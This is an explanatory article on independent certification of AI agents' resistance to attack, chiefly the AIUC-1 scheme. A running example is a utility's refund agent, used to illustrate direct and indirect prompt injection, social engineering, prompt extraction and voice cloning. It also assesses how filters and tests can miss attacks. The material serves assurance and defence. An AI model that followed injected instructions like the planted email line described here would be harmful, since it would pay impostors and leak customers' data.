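# Third-party certification of adversarial robustness in voice, text and retrieval-augmented AI agents

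## What is being certified, and who certifies it

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a set goal. It can write answers and also take actions through tools, such as opening an account record, sending an email or paying out money. Businesses use these agents to serve customers by phone and chat, often with no employee following the conversation. Some people may try to talk an agent out of its rules, extract another customer's data from it, or plant instructions in a document that it will process later. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand such attempts.

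A company that buys an agent can seldom test it against adversarial attacks itself, and it has reason to discount the seller's assurances. One answer is third-party certification, in which a body independent of the seller states that a defined system met specified criteria at a stated time. The best-documented scheme made for agents is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in the United States. Certification is much older than AI. Its vocabulary grew out of certifying manufactured goods, and it fits them better than it fits an agent whose documents change every day.

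### An example agent

Suppose an electricity supplier runs an agent that answers customers by phone and chat. It looks up help articles and customers' emails, and it can refund up to $100 without staff approval.

The agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The supplier's engineers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that starts every conversation and covers matters such as the refund policy. A retrieval component searches the help articles and the mailbox for passages relevant to the customer's question and adds them to the model's input, which makes this a retrieval-augmented agent. Memory keeps facts from one conversation for use in later ones. The tools are functions that the model can call, one to open an account record and another to issue a refund. Permissions determine which records the tools can access and how much they can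 refund. Filters screen incoming messages and outgoing replies. On the phone line, a speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text and a speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound.

A customer call can involve nearly all of these components. Suppose a woman says that the supplier took her last payment twice. The recogniser transcribes the sentence, the input filter lets it pass, and retrieval fetches an article on duplicate payments and an email she sent last week. The model takes all of this as input and asks the refund tool for $62. The tool checks the request against its permissions and pays. The model then drafts a confirmation, and the synthesiser speaks it.

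The $100 limit shows why a test of the model alone does not cover this system. If the refund tool's code rejects larger sums, an attacker who controls the whole conversation still gets at most $100 from any one refund. If the limit is only a sentence in the system prompt, the same attacker might get $5,000. The model and its test result are the same in both cases. A model test also misses a speech recogniser that mistakes one account number for another, and a mailbox that any stranger can write to. It can also overstate the risk, since a filter may stop an attack that would have worked on the model alone.

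AIUC's *Response to Consultation* also concludes that an assessment limited to the underlying model cannot establish whether a configured deployment has appropriate controls. The company sent the response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC would have assessments cover model versions, prompts, retrieval sources, memory, tools, credentials, spending limits and points of human approval, among other things. The company discloses a commercial interest in third-party assessment, but the refund example supports the same conclusion without relying on AIUC. The system under test is the exact configuration that was examined, including its model version, prompts, documents, tools, permissions, filters and channels.

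### Ways of attacking it

Prompt injection is the attack most specific to language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it to combining untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party. The supplier's instructions, the retrieved email and the customer's message all reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight, but this learned tendency is much less reliable than a password check. The taxonomy calls an injection direct if the attacker controls only their own side of the conversation, and indirect if they control an outside resource that the system uses.

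| Attack | What it is | On the electricity supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | An instruction from the person talking to the agent that tries to override its rules | A customer types that the refund policy changed this morning and that the agent should apply the version in his message |
| Indirect prompt injection | An instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as a document, email or tool result | An email about a meter reading ends with a line telling the agent to credit the sender's account; retrieval brings it up a week later |
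| Social engineering of an agent | Getting the agent to break policy by a false identity, pretext or pressure, without any technical trick | A caller poses as the account holder's husband and pleads for the refund to go to his own card |
| Prompt or data extraction | Getting the agent to disclose its hidden instructions or confidential information | A chat user asks the agent to recite its internal guidance on goodwill refunds |
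| Voice cloning | Capturing a voice in order to imitate it | Someone records the agent's synthetic voice and builds a copy for a fake supplier hotline |

In this table, "voice extraction" can mean either getting a voice agent to speak confidential information or capturing a voice in order to clone it. These have different victims and need different tests, so a reader can learn very little from the term alone on a certificate.

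The rows also overlap. The first three describe how an attacker gets in, while extraction describes what the attacker wants, and a hidden instruction in an email can be used to extract data. Direct injection and social engineering are even harder to tell apart, because both may consist of ordinary polite sentences. Injection tries to change the agent's instructions, whereas the false husband supplies false facts for the agent to apply its instructions to. An agent that always followed its policy could still pay him if the policy accepts a date of birth as proof of identity and he knows his wife's. Good results against injection are therefore weak evidence of resistance to social engineering. The terminology is also unsettled. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues defines prompt extraction and both kinds of injection, but it has no entry for social engineering or for attack success rate,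 the measure testers usually report.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the attacker reached his goal, and it comes in two versions:

- per attempt: successful attempts ÷ all attempts
- per task: attacked tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded ÷ all attacked tasks

A task here is one goal in one situation, such as obtaining a refund on a stranger's account. If a tester sets 50 tasks for the electricity supplier's agent, makes 10 attempts at each, and succeeds 20 times in all, the rate per attempt is 20 out of 500, or 4%. The rate per task is the share of tasks with at least one success. It is 4% if the tester succeeds on every attempt at two tasks, and 40% if the tester succeeds once at each of 20 tasks. In the second case, the agent is open to a much wider range of attacks, and an attacker who can simply ring back will care more about the 40% than the 4%. More attempts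 at the same tasks can raise the per-task rate but not lower it, so a per-task rate means little unless the number of attempts is reported with it.

Both versions also depend on the judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. If the agent announces a $500 refund but the tool blocks the payment, a judge that reads the transcript may count the attack as a success, while one that checks the ledger will not.

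### Tests, audits, certificates and proofs

The claim that an agent resists prompt injection can be based on four different things. ISO/IEC 17000, the common vocabulary of conformity assessment, defines three of them. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something meets stated requirements.

ISO (2020) defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. "Twenty of 500 attempts obtained a refund" is a test result, but it is neither a pass nor a fail until somebody sets a threshold.

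In an audit, the auditor gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively to establish how far the object fulfils requirements set beforehand. An auditor of the supplier's agent could confirm, without sending it any hostile messages, that the refund tool's configuration contains the $100 limit, that logs record every tool call, and that someone on the staff reads those logs.

A certificate of conformity is a third party's statement, based on a review and a decision, that specified requirements have been shown to be met. ISO adds that the statement does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. How much a buyer can learn from it depends on the requirements, which ISO says may be detailed or general. If a supplier were required only to have an outside party test the agent for prompt injection every quarter, an agent that failed half its tests could still truthfully be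 certified. A requirement that fewer than 1% of attempts in a named test succeed would instead limit the agent's failure rate on that test.

AIUC also distinguishes certification, which ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria, from what it calls deployment-specific assurance, which evaluates whether the controls in a particular deployment are well designed and work. It says neither term should imply a guarantee of safety.

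A mathematical proof guarantees only that no attack within a stated limit changes the outcome. It might establish, for instance, that altering up to three words of a message can never change a filter's decision. Research papers call this "certified robustness", but "provable robustness" is less likely to mislead, because no certifier needs to be involved.

### Who does what

Conformity assessment activities are classified by who carries them out. Suppose the electricity supplier buys its agent from a software vendor. Testing by the vendor is first-party assessment, and testing by the supplier, as a prospective user, is second-party assessment. ISO defines a third party as independent of the provider and having no user interest in the object being assessed. If the vendor hires a consultancy to attack the agent on its behalf and controls the work, the activity still counts as first-party.

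Behind a third-party certificate there are five roles:

- The scheme owner develops and maintains the scheme, that is, the rules that say what kind of object is eligible, which requirements apply and how assessors should check them.
- The tester attacks the agent and records what happens.
- The auditor examines the controls and the evidence for them.
- The certifier, or certification body in the standards, reviews the findings, decides, and issues the certificate.
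- The accreditation body assesses the assessors: it attests that a certifier or a laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities.

One organisation may hold several of these roles. ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO, 2012), the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, expressly allows the scheme owner to be the certifier. In AIUC-1, for example, AIUC maintains the scheme, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while external auditors assess the controls. An accreditation body's authority may come from a government, contracts, market acceptance or the scheme owner, so a reader who sees "accredited" needs to know who granted the accreditation and what it covers.

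ISO/IEC 17065 guards against the obvious conflicts of interest mainly by separating people and activities. The *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021), a working document from the American accreditation body IAS, lists the standard's clauses. A certifier may not design, supply or maintain what it certifies, or offer its clients consultancy on doing so. For example, a firm that built the electricity supplier's input filter could not certify the agent. A certifier also may not suggest that certification would be faster or cost less with a particular consultant. It may run the tests itself, but the person who reviews the results and the person or committee that makes the certification decision must have had no part in the evaluation. The same person may review and decide. Clients pay fees, and the certifier must make general information about them available.

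In third-party certification, the certifier issues the final statement, but others can do the evaluation behind it. The clauses that IAS lists allow a certifier to outsource evaluation even to bodies that are not independent, such as the client's own laboratory, provided the certifier manages the work in a way that gives confidence in the results and keeps records to justify that confidence. A certifier may also rely on tests done before the application if it takes responsibility for them. A buyer therefore needs to ask who carried out the adversarial tests as well as who issued the certificate.

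There may be few people able to carry out the attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that few organisations can rigorously assess the most advanced models from outside, and that results are hard to compare because there are no technical standards for evaluating the models' capabilities. The Forum is discussing models rather than deployed agents, but its distinction between two kinds of outside assessment applies to agents too. Some assessors check the developer's own evaluations by rerunning them or reviewing the method, while others use their own methods. For the electricity supplier's agent, the first kind of assessment could confirm that the vendor counted its 500 attempts correctly, but only the second is likely to find an attack the vendor never thought of.

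None of these rules automatically binds a certifier of AI agents. ISO/IEC 17065 applies where an accreditation body, a government or a scheme owner adopts it as a criterion, and it does not set requirements for how schemes are developed. ISO confirmed the 2012 text in 2024 and now lists it for revision. On 28 August, the German standards institute DIN (2026) published a draft based on the final international draft, with comments open until 28 October.

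### What a certificate has to state

To rely on a certificate, a reader needs to know which system it covers, against which attacks, and until when. The standard's minimum contents provide part of this information. The clauses in the IAS checklist require the document to identify the certifier, the client, the date of the grant and the scope, and to give an expiry date if the certification expires after a set period. ISO defines the scope as identifying the certified product, process or service, the standards it complies with (including their publication dates), and the scheme.

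That definition leaves open how precisely the certificate must identify the system. "Customer service agent, version 4" might satisfy it. A useful entry for the electricity supplier would name the model version, the dated system prompt, the retrieval sources (the help centre and the mailbox), the refund tool with its $100 cap, and both channels, because a test over chat does not cover the phone line. The problem grows when a vendor certifies a platform and hundreds of customers then add their own prompts and tools. AIUC itself advises financial institutions that provider-level certificates can inform their checks but do not show that a specific use is properly configured and controlled.

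A scope statement refers to a standard for the attacks, so the reader has to consult that standard. The important details are which rows of the table above the tester tried, through which channel, how often, and who judged the outcome. Whether the tester used a static test set or adaptive attacks matters just as much. A static test set is a fixed list of attacks written before anyone saw this agent, whereas the tester revises adaptive attacks in response to how the agent and its defences behave. Because real attackers can also adapt, passing a static test shows only that the agent blocks the attacks on the list.

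The end date is the least fixed of the three. An expiry date is compulsory only if the certification expires. A certificate stays valid through surveillance, which ISO defines as the systematic repetition of assessment activities. A certifier that lets a client keep using its mark for a service must carry out surveillance periodically. The client must report without delay any change that may affect its ability to conform, and the certifier then decides whether to evaluate again. For agents, AIUC proposes the notion of a material change, meaning one that could alter the risk, the effect of a control or an earlier test conclusion. A new model version plainly qualifies, but it is harder to say whether a help article rewritten by the electricity supplier does. Somebody at the supplier has to decide that before the certifier hears of the change.

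## How an AIUC-1 certificate is produced

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025 and also sells insurance for agents that hold the certificate. The 15 July 2026 release contains 51 active requirements under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. AIUC may update the requirements every quarter, so certificates issued in March and September can be based on different requirements.

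An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months and usually takes four to eight weeks to obtain, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide on the website of ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds a certificate. Schellman, an American audit firm and the first that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard, gives the same range in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026).

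### From scoping to certificate

The process begins with scoping, which determines the agent to examine and the requirements that apply. These depend partly on what the agent can do, so an agent that speaks or writes code must meet requirements that a plain chat agent does not. Companies with several agents choose which to certify, and Schellman says they typically start with the riskiest, meaning those with the most autonomy or the most sensitive data. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows belong to it. The vendor of the electricity supplier's agent could include the chat channel and the help centre but leave out the phone line and the mailbox. The certificate would be accurate, but it would not cover the route by which a stranger's email reaches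 the model.

AIUC's staff then carry out a gap assessment, checking the policies, technical documents, safeguards and test procedures for anything missing. They might find that the $100 refund limit exists only in the system prompt, and the engineers would then move it into the refund tool's code. Limebear describes this remediation as the vendor's job, but Schellman says AIUC's team works with the client to develop what is missing, including policies and technical implementation. The work Schellman describes comes close to the consultancy that ISO/IEC 17065 forbids certifiers to offer. Whether or not the standard binds AIUC, a certifier that helps design a safeguard will later be judging its own advice.

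AIUC then runs a technical evaluation, attacking the agent in the production system that customers use. It tests for prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. It bases the scenarios on real incidents.

A company can repair an agent that fails a scenario and still have it certified. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from Intercom, which makes the customer service agent Fin, describes the outcome of this step as vulnerabilities identified and mitigated. Sensiba, another audit firm, also places repairs before certification. The certificate therefore describes the repaired agent. Fixing faults is much of the point of testing, but engineers who know which messages caused the failures can block those messages and leave the underlying weakness in place. A buyer should ask whether AIUC retested the agent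 with only the failed scenarios or also with new variants of them.

In the last stage, an accredited auditor audits the controls by examining evidence such as production code, configuration and logs. The vendor then receives the certificate, a badge for its marketing and an audit report. The report gives a full breakdown of results and is far more useful to a buyer than the badge. It is 100 pages long, according to the notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from Schellman.

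### What the standard requires

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that the vendor "should" or "may" put in place. Limebear counts 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional, depending on what the agent does. AIUC also describes some whole requirements as optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007) and giving users a way to pause, stop or redirect the agent (C009), so an agent can hold a certificate without either.

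The requirement that deals most directly with attacks is B001, "Third-party testing of adversarial robustness". It asks for a testing programme to validate the system's resilience against adversarial inputs and prompt injection. The vendor should draw up a taxonomy of adversarial risks, have the system tested at least quarterly, keep secure records of test cases and outcomes, and assign an owner and a deadline to the repairs. AIUC gives six examples of suitable tests:

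- structured red-teaming, in which people play the attacker according to a plan
- prompt injection assessments
- jailbreaking attempts, which try to get the model past the limits that its developer trained into it
- adversarial perturbation testing, which makes small changes to an input, such as swapped characters, to see whether the system's response changes
- semantic manipulation, a term that AIUC leaves undefined
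- simulated malicious tool invocations

This list does not distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection, so testers could satisfy the wording by only typing hostile messages into the supplier's chat window, without planting an instruction in the mailbox. It also does not name social engineering. "Semantic manipulation" might include a caller who poses as the account holder's husband, or it might mean only rewording a forbidden request. B001 does not name prompt extraction, data extraction or voice cloning either, and it does not specify whether testers must adapt their attacks to the agent's defences. Its suggested risk taxonomy is the 2023 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack classification, although AIUC cites the 2025 edition among its own sources.

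AIUC's tests may well go further than the public text requires, so these omissions do not show that AIUC skips the attacks. The six tests are only examples, other requirements (A003 to A006) call for safeguards against data exposure, and AIUC's technical evaluation covers data leakage. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, mentions injections hidden in a tool's output as one variant that such test scenarios can include. But a buyer who knows only that an agent meets B001 cannot conclude that anyone tested it with attacks through its documents.

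Several other requirements bear on attacks. Some call for a safeguard and others for a test by an outside party:

| Requirement | What it asks for | On the electricity supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|
| B002: Detect adversarial input | Monitoring and alerts for injection patterns, incident logs, quarterly reviews of the detection rules | Staff get an alert when one chat user sends 40 refund requests in an hour |
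| B005: Real-time input filtering | Automated moderation before a message reaches the model | A filter stops a message that claims to replace the refund policy |
| B006: Prevent unauthorised agent actions | Technical limits on the services that the agent can use, with alerts when it tries to exceed them | The agent cannot connect to the payroll system, and any attempt raises an alert |
| C010: Harmful outputs | Outside test at least every three months | A tester tries to provoke insults or dangerous advice about wiring |
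| C011: Out-of-scope outputs | Outside test at least every three months | A tester asks for medical advice |
| C012: Customer-defined risk | Outside test, at least every three months, of further risks in the vendor's own taxonomy | A tester tries to learn from a household's meter readings whether anyone is at home |
| D003: Restrict unsafe tool calls | Approved tools only, checks on parameters, rate limits, transaction caps, logs | The refund tool's code rejects a request for $101 |
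| D004: Tool calls | Outside test at least every three months | A tester tries to obtain $5,000 or open a stranger's record |

D003 gives the strongest protection in the table, because a cap in the tool's code does not depend on the model. AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as its example for the Financial Stability Board. The evidence would include the tool's authorisation settings, transaction limits and call records, and testers would then attempt unauthorised actions under D004. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplementary control.

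B005 is weaker because it requires a filter but makes it optional to check how often the filter misses an attack or blocks an innocent message. An auditor could confirm that the supplier's filter is switched on without learning whether it works. The adversarial tests partly make up for this, since hostile messages have to pass the filter to reach the model. C012 can only be as broad as the taxonomy that the vendor writes for itself. If the vendor never thinks of meter readings as a way to find empty houses, nobody has to test for it.

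None of the requirements or controls contains a numerical pass mark. The only performance figure in the July text is a 10% shift in either direction on the vendor's evaluations, given as an example of a system change that needs formal approval (E004). A threshold could still appear in the detailed evidence items, which AIUC keeps in a separate online registry, or in an individual test plan. AIUC recommends that assurance reports record their acceptance criteria.

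The descriptions aimed at buyers do not make clear whether an agent can fail some tests and still be certified. Limebear says that the standard produces quantified pass and fail rates for each risk category, while according to the podcast notes, an agent either passes thousands of adversarial scans or does not. If AIUC accepts some failures, the buyer needs to know how many there were and how serious they were.

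### Who makes the award

AIUC and ElevenLabs differ on who decides whether to issue the certificate. AIUC says it issues the certificate after reviewing the assessment materials. Schellman (2026) agrees, and describes its part as collecting evidence, reporting and giving "certification guidance". Sensiba sends its audit report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Limebear's guide for ElevenLabs instead says the auditor evaluates all the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate.

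The accounts may differ partly in wording. Schellman also says that the audit determines whether the agent conforms to the standard, so the auditor may decide conformity while AIUC decides whether to award the certificate. Still, the scheme owner and two firms that carry out the audits are better placed to know than a client. By their account, AIUC both tests and certifies. ISO/IEC 17065 requires a body that does both to separate its evaluators from its decision-makers, but AIUC's description of the model to the Financial Stability Board does not mention this separation.

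AIUC also decides who may audit. The audit firm Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026 and full accreditation after a "witness audit", in which AIUC scrutinised its assessment of Cresta, an AI customer-service platform (Sensiba, 2026). This is a reasonable check of an auditor's competence, but Zeltser worries that nobody oversees AIUC in a comparable way, so AIUC-1's status as a standard rests on AIUC's own authority. He also points out that vendors choose their auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and promises of fast, easy audits have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, the usual American report on a service company's security controls.

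In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, joined AIUC to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the offering as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 combined. The partnership lends AIUC-1 some of the accounting profession's standing, but it is not a substitute for an outside body examining AIUC's competence and impartiality. When Sensiba announced its full accreditation in November, it still named AIUC as the accrediting body.

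### Retests and renewal

AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter during the certificate's 12 months. If the supplier's agent received its certificate at the start of March, retests would be due around June, September and December, and the full set of technical and legal controls would be audited again the following March. AIUC can add new kinds of attack to the tests as it updates the standard. Because agents change often, quarterly testing is an advantage over a purely annual audit, although the vendor may replace the model a week after a retest.

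Mindgard reports that AIUC publishes no procedure for remediation or a grace period, so it is unclear what happens when an agent fails a quarterly retest. The certificate's meaning in the months after a failure would depend on whether AIUC suspended it, allowed a month for repairs or left it in force until the annual audit. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

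### What certificate holders disclose

ElevenLabs was the first voice AI company to obtain the certificate, and its case is among the best documented. It sells ElevenAgents, a platform that other businesses use to build agents that talk to customers. ElevenLabs says its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment".

Neither that announcement nor Limebear's guide gives the number of failed tests, overall or by category. They also omit the attack success rate, the tested agents' model versions, prompts and tools, and how AIUC judged success. The total of 5,835 tests indicates effort, but a reader cannot tell whether the agents resisted all the attacks or most of them, or how many of the tests were attacks on a phone line. Some of the missing figures should be in the audit report, which a prospective customer can ask for.

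ElevenLabs also tells its customers that agents built on the platform are "up to 75% of the way towards certification". Limebear describes this as up to 75% of the requirements already met. Three quarters of 51 requirements is about 38, which would leave at least 13 for the customer. The figure doesn't weight requirements by risk. The platform can supply a filter, activity logs and a notice that the caller is speaking to an AI, but ElevenLabs cannot know in advance that a customer will attach a refund tool with no cap in its code. The customer's remaining requirements may therefore cover most of the risk specific to its own agent.

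Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, had its voice agent certified, which answers enquiries around the clock. Limebear reports that certification took four weeks and that configuring the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. These figures show how little time and effort certification can take for an agent built on a certified platform, but they don't measure the agent's resistance to attack.

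UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, reports more than 2,000 evaluations, with Schellman as auditor. It names the products covered (Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot), which is more detail than many announcements give. However, the press release does not identify the configuration tested or include a failure count or attack success rate. UiPath is also a founding technical contributor to AIUC-1, and ElevenLabs contributes to the voice requirements. Some early certificate holders therefore helped to set the requirements they met, although companies with relevant experience commonly help to write industry standards.

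BlackLine, which makes accounting software, said in November 2026 that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" with an AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). ElevenLabs, UiPath and Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to audit firms, had each already claimed to be the first in a different category.

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, but the promotional language often goes further. In Fieldguide's press release, Dattani says that auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy for enterprises". *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards body BSI's page offering the certification, says it helps demonstrate that agents are safe, secure and reliable enough for real-world use. The statement to the Board is more accurate, because a scheme whose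 public text sets no maximum failure rate can show that an agent went through testing and repair, but not that it is safe to deploy in a particular business.

### Insurance and the conflict of interest

Insurance was part of AIUC's plan from the beginning. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that the potential liability is much bigger than with earlier software because agents are meant to do the work themselves. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reported that AIUC launched with policies for losses of up to $50 million, which it said were backed by "the world's most trusted insurers". ElevenLabs's certificate allowed it to take out the first policy for AI voice agents. The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leakage, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs*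 (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist.

Critics object to how many roles AIUC holds. According to Zeltser, it writes the framework, runs the technical evaluations, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He reports security researcher Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. As author of the standard, AIUC is free to choose requirements that its clients can meet. As tester, it delays a paying client whenever it finds a failure, and every certificate it issues adds a possible insurance customer.

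Zeltser compares the arrangement with that of credit rating agencies, which charge the companies whose debt they rate. That practice contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. TBPN Digest says AIUC modelled its standard on SOC 2 and on the ratings of Moody's, which is itself a credit rating agency.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives AIUC a reason to test strictly, because AIUC also suffers if it certifies a weak agent that then causes an insured loss. Rating agencies in 2008 had no such exposure to the debt they rated. The reply is sound, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears.

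Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It says AIUC designs the cover, sets the price and earns a commission, part of which may depend on how low losses are, while a partner insurer, such as Beazley, issues the policy and pays the claims. To use invented figures, if a vendor pays $200,000 for a year's cover and AIUC keeps 20%, a $3 million claim costs the insurer $3 million. AIUC may lose a bonus for low losses and the $40,000 it would have earned on renewal. This gives AIUC a reason to be careful, but a much weaker one than if it had to pay the claim.

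The incentive also applies to only some certificates and some attacks. Insurance is a separate purchase, so a loss at a certified company without a policy produces no claim. TBPN Digest describes cover for hallucinations and data leakage, which does not obviously extend to a refund that the supplier's agent pays to an impostor. If such a payment falls outside the policy, the insurance gives AIUC no direct financial reason to test more strictly for this kind of attack.

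The partner insurers may be the better safeguard. An insurer that pays the claims has good reason to examine AIUC's tests and to withdraw if certified agents cost it too much, and AIUC can't sell insurance without such a partner. This check is slow because claims have to accumulate first. The insurer can also protect its profits through exclusions and higher premiums, without making the agent harder to attack.

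AIUC runs the technical evaluation for every AIUC-1 certificate, which also creates a problem for insurers. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become a source of "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's scenarios omit a form of attack, that attack may go untested in every certified agent, and an insurer that covers many of them could receive the claims together.

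## What other certificates and product tests examine

Under AIUC-1, outside testers attack the agent every quarter. Most other documents a vendor can show a buyer cover something other than the agent, such as how the company manages AI, its security controls, or a protective product that screens the agent's traffic. The table compares them by what the assessor examines, whether the assessor attacks it, what counts as a pass, and when the result expires.

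| Scheme | Object examined | Does the assessor attack it? | What counts as a pass | When the result expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI | No | The auditor finds the requirements met and serious failings corrected | After three years, with yearly surveillance audits |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls | No | No pass mark; the auditor gives an opinion | No expiry date; the report covers a past date or period |
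| HITRUST's AI security certification | Security controls around an AI system | No, the assessor scores evidence | A high enough score | After one or two years, depending on the wider HITRUST assessment it accompanies |
| STAR for AI | An AI provider's controls | No, but auditors look for records of attacks by others | The provider has the listed controls in place | The underlying controls call for an independent assessment at least yearly |
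| SecureIQLab's AI security test | A product that screens an AI application's traffic | Yes | No pass mark; scores from 0 to 100% | No expiry date |
| NSS Labs' AI protection test | The same kind of product | Yes | Results for each supported capability, with no single winner | No expiry date |
| Principles Based Assurance (UK) | One version of a connected product | No, the assessor reviews the vendor's evidence | A grade for each claim | With the next version |

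### Audits of management and controls

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation governs its development or use of AI. An auditor would check that the electricity supplier had assessed the risks of its agent, put someone in charge of them and planned how to test and monitor the agent. The supplier has to define how it tests its AI systems, but it largely chooses the tests itself. The standard does not require an outside party to attack the systems, and it sets no maximum attack success rate.

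A SOC 2 report contains more detail. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. The Type 2 report lists the auditor's test of each control and any exceptions. A buyer might learn from it whether an engineer can change the refund tool's code without a colleague's approval. This matters because the $100 cap protects the supplier only as long as nobody can quietly remove it, and an attacker using the chat window would not discover this weakness. But the criteria do not require prompt injection testing, so a buyer who wants it needs the combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering or a separate test.

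HITRUST, an American organisation whose certificates are common in health care, offers a certification for AI security. Its assessors work mainly from documents and samples. One draft requirement covers evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input so that a model misjudges it, and poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data. The applicant must evaluate whether its models need extra protection, such as training on hostile examples. It must document the evaluation, repeat it at least every six months and after security incidents, and carry out any measures it finds necessary. The assessor examines the applicant's policy, procedure, evidence of implementation, measurements and handling of problems. An applicant that concludes it needs no extra measures does not have to add any, and the suggested procedures do not require the assessor to check that conclusion by attacking the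 model.

This requirement also applies only to non-generative models that the organisation produces itself, so it would not cover the language model in the supplier's agent. It might cover the input filter if the supplier had trained its own classifier to recognise hostile messages.

STAR for AI is the assurance programme of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. At the first level, providers publish answers about their own controls. A higher level adds third-party certification. The controls come from the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, and the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) explain how to audit them at companies that build applications on AI models. The guidelines place more emphasis on adversarial testing than the other audits described here. Auditors should look for records of red-teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists,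 and confirm that periodic red-teaming includes complex, multilingual and multimodal attacks and that the company has improved its input checks in response.

The control itself requires only independent audits "according to relevant standards at least annually". The Alliance includes the search for red-team records in its guidance on checking that control, and tells auditors to use their own judgement in applying the guidance. A thorough red-team report is good evidence, but it comes from the red team rather than the auditor, and its value depends on the system and attacks the team chose. The guidelines also have auditors obtain existing assurance reports, including SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates for information security, and check whether AI risks were in scope. Without that check, an assessment could rest on several other audits in which nobody had examined the agent.

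### Laboratory tests of protective products

Two laboratories in Austin, Texas, have published methods for attacking products that companies buy to protect AI applications. SecureIQLab's plan covers products often called AI firewalls, which inspect the text passing into and out of a language model. The NSS Labs method likewise covers products that operate outside the model, application or agent. In the example of the electricity supplier's agent, both methods would test the filters.

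SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) sets out 32 scenarios. Eight concern the input, including direct and indirect prompt injection, and 13 concern the output, including attempts to extract personal data or the system prompt. Three concern retrieval, including one with instructions hidden in documents that the application fetches. The other eight contain no attack and check for false positives, which are harmless messages that the product blocks. For example, the product should let through a training text about prompt injection, and it should not mistake every 16-digit number for a payment card, which would matter to an electricity supplier whose account numbers had 16 digits. None of the 32 scenarios is about impersonation, so a perfect score would not show how the supplier's agent treats the caller who poses as the account holder's husband.

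The laboratory builds its own AI applications and fills them with synthetic data, including planted strings whose appearance in an answer reveals a leak. It installs each product with the vendor's recommended default settings. Testers run prepared attacks several times, mostly by script, and add manual attempts. They then score each attack by two outcomes, whether the product blocked it and whether it logged it:

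- blocked and logged: 100%
- blocked but not logged: 75%
- logged but not blocked: 25%
- neither: 0%

Credit for logging makes sense because staff cannot investigate an attack they never hear of, but it makes an average score hard to interpret. If all tests carry equal weight, a product that blocks every attack but logs none scores 75%. A product that blocks and logs three quarters of the attacks and misses the rest gets the same score, even though it lets a quarter of them reach the model. A buyer therefore needs separate counts for blocking and logging, which the laboratory plans to document.

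SecureIQLab (2026) says that its testing platform generates and adapts scenarios, and its head of engineering warns that static scripts are out of date before results appear. But a comparison of 18 products is fair only if all of them face the same attacks, which rules out revising a prepared attack to beat one product. The plan's manual red-teaming could add some adaptation, but the scores become less comparable the more testers tailor their attempts to each product.

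The scenarios also follow OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks to language-model applications. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has since issued a new list that still ranks prompt injection first, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026).

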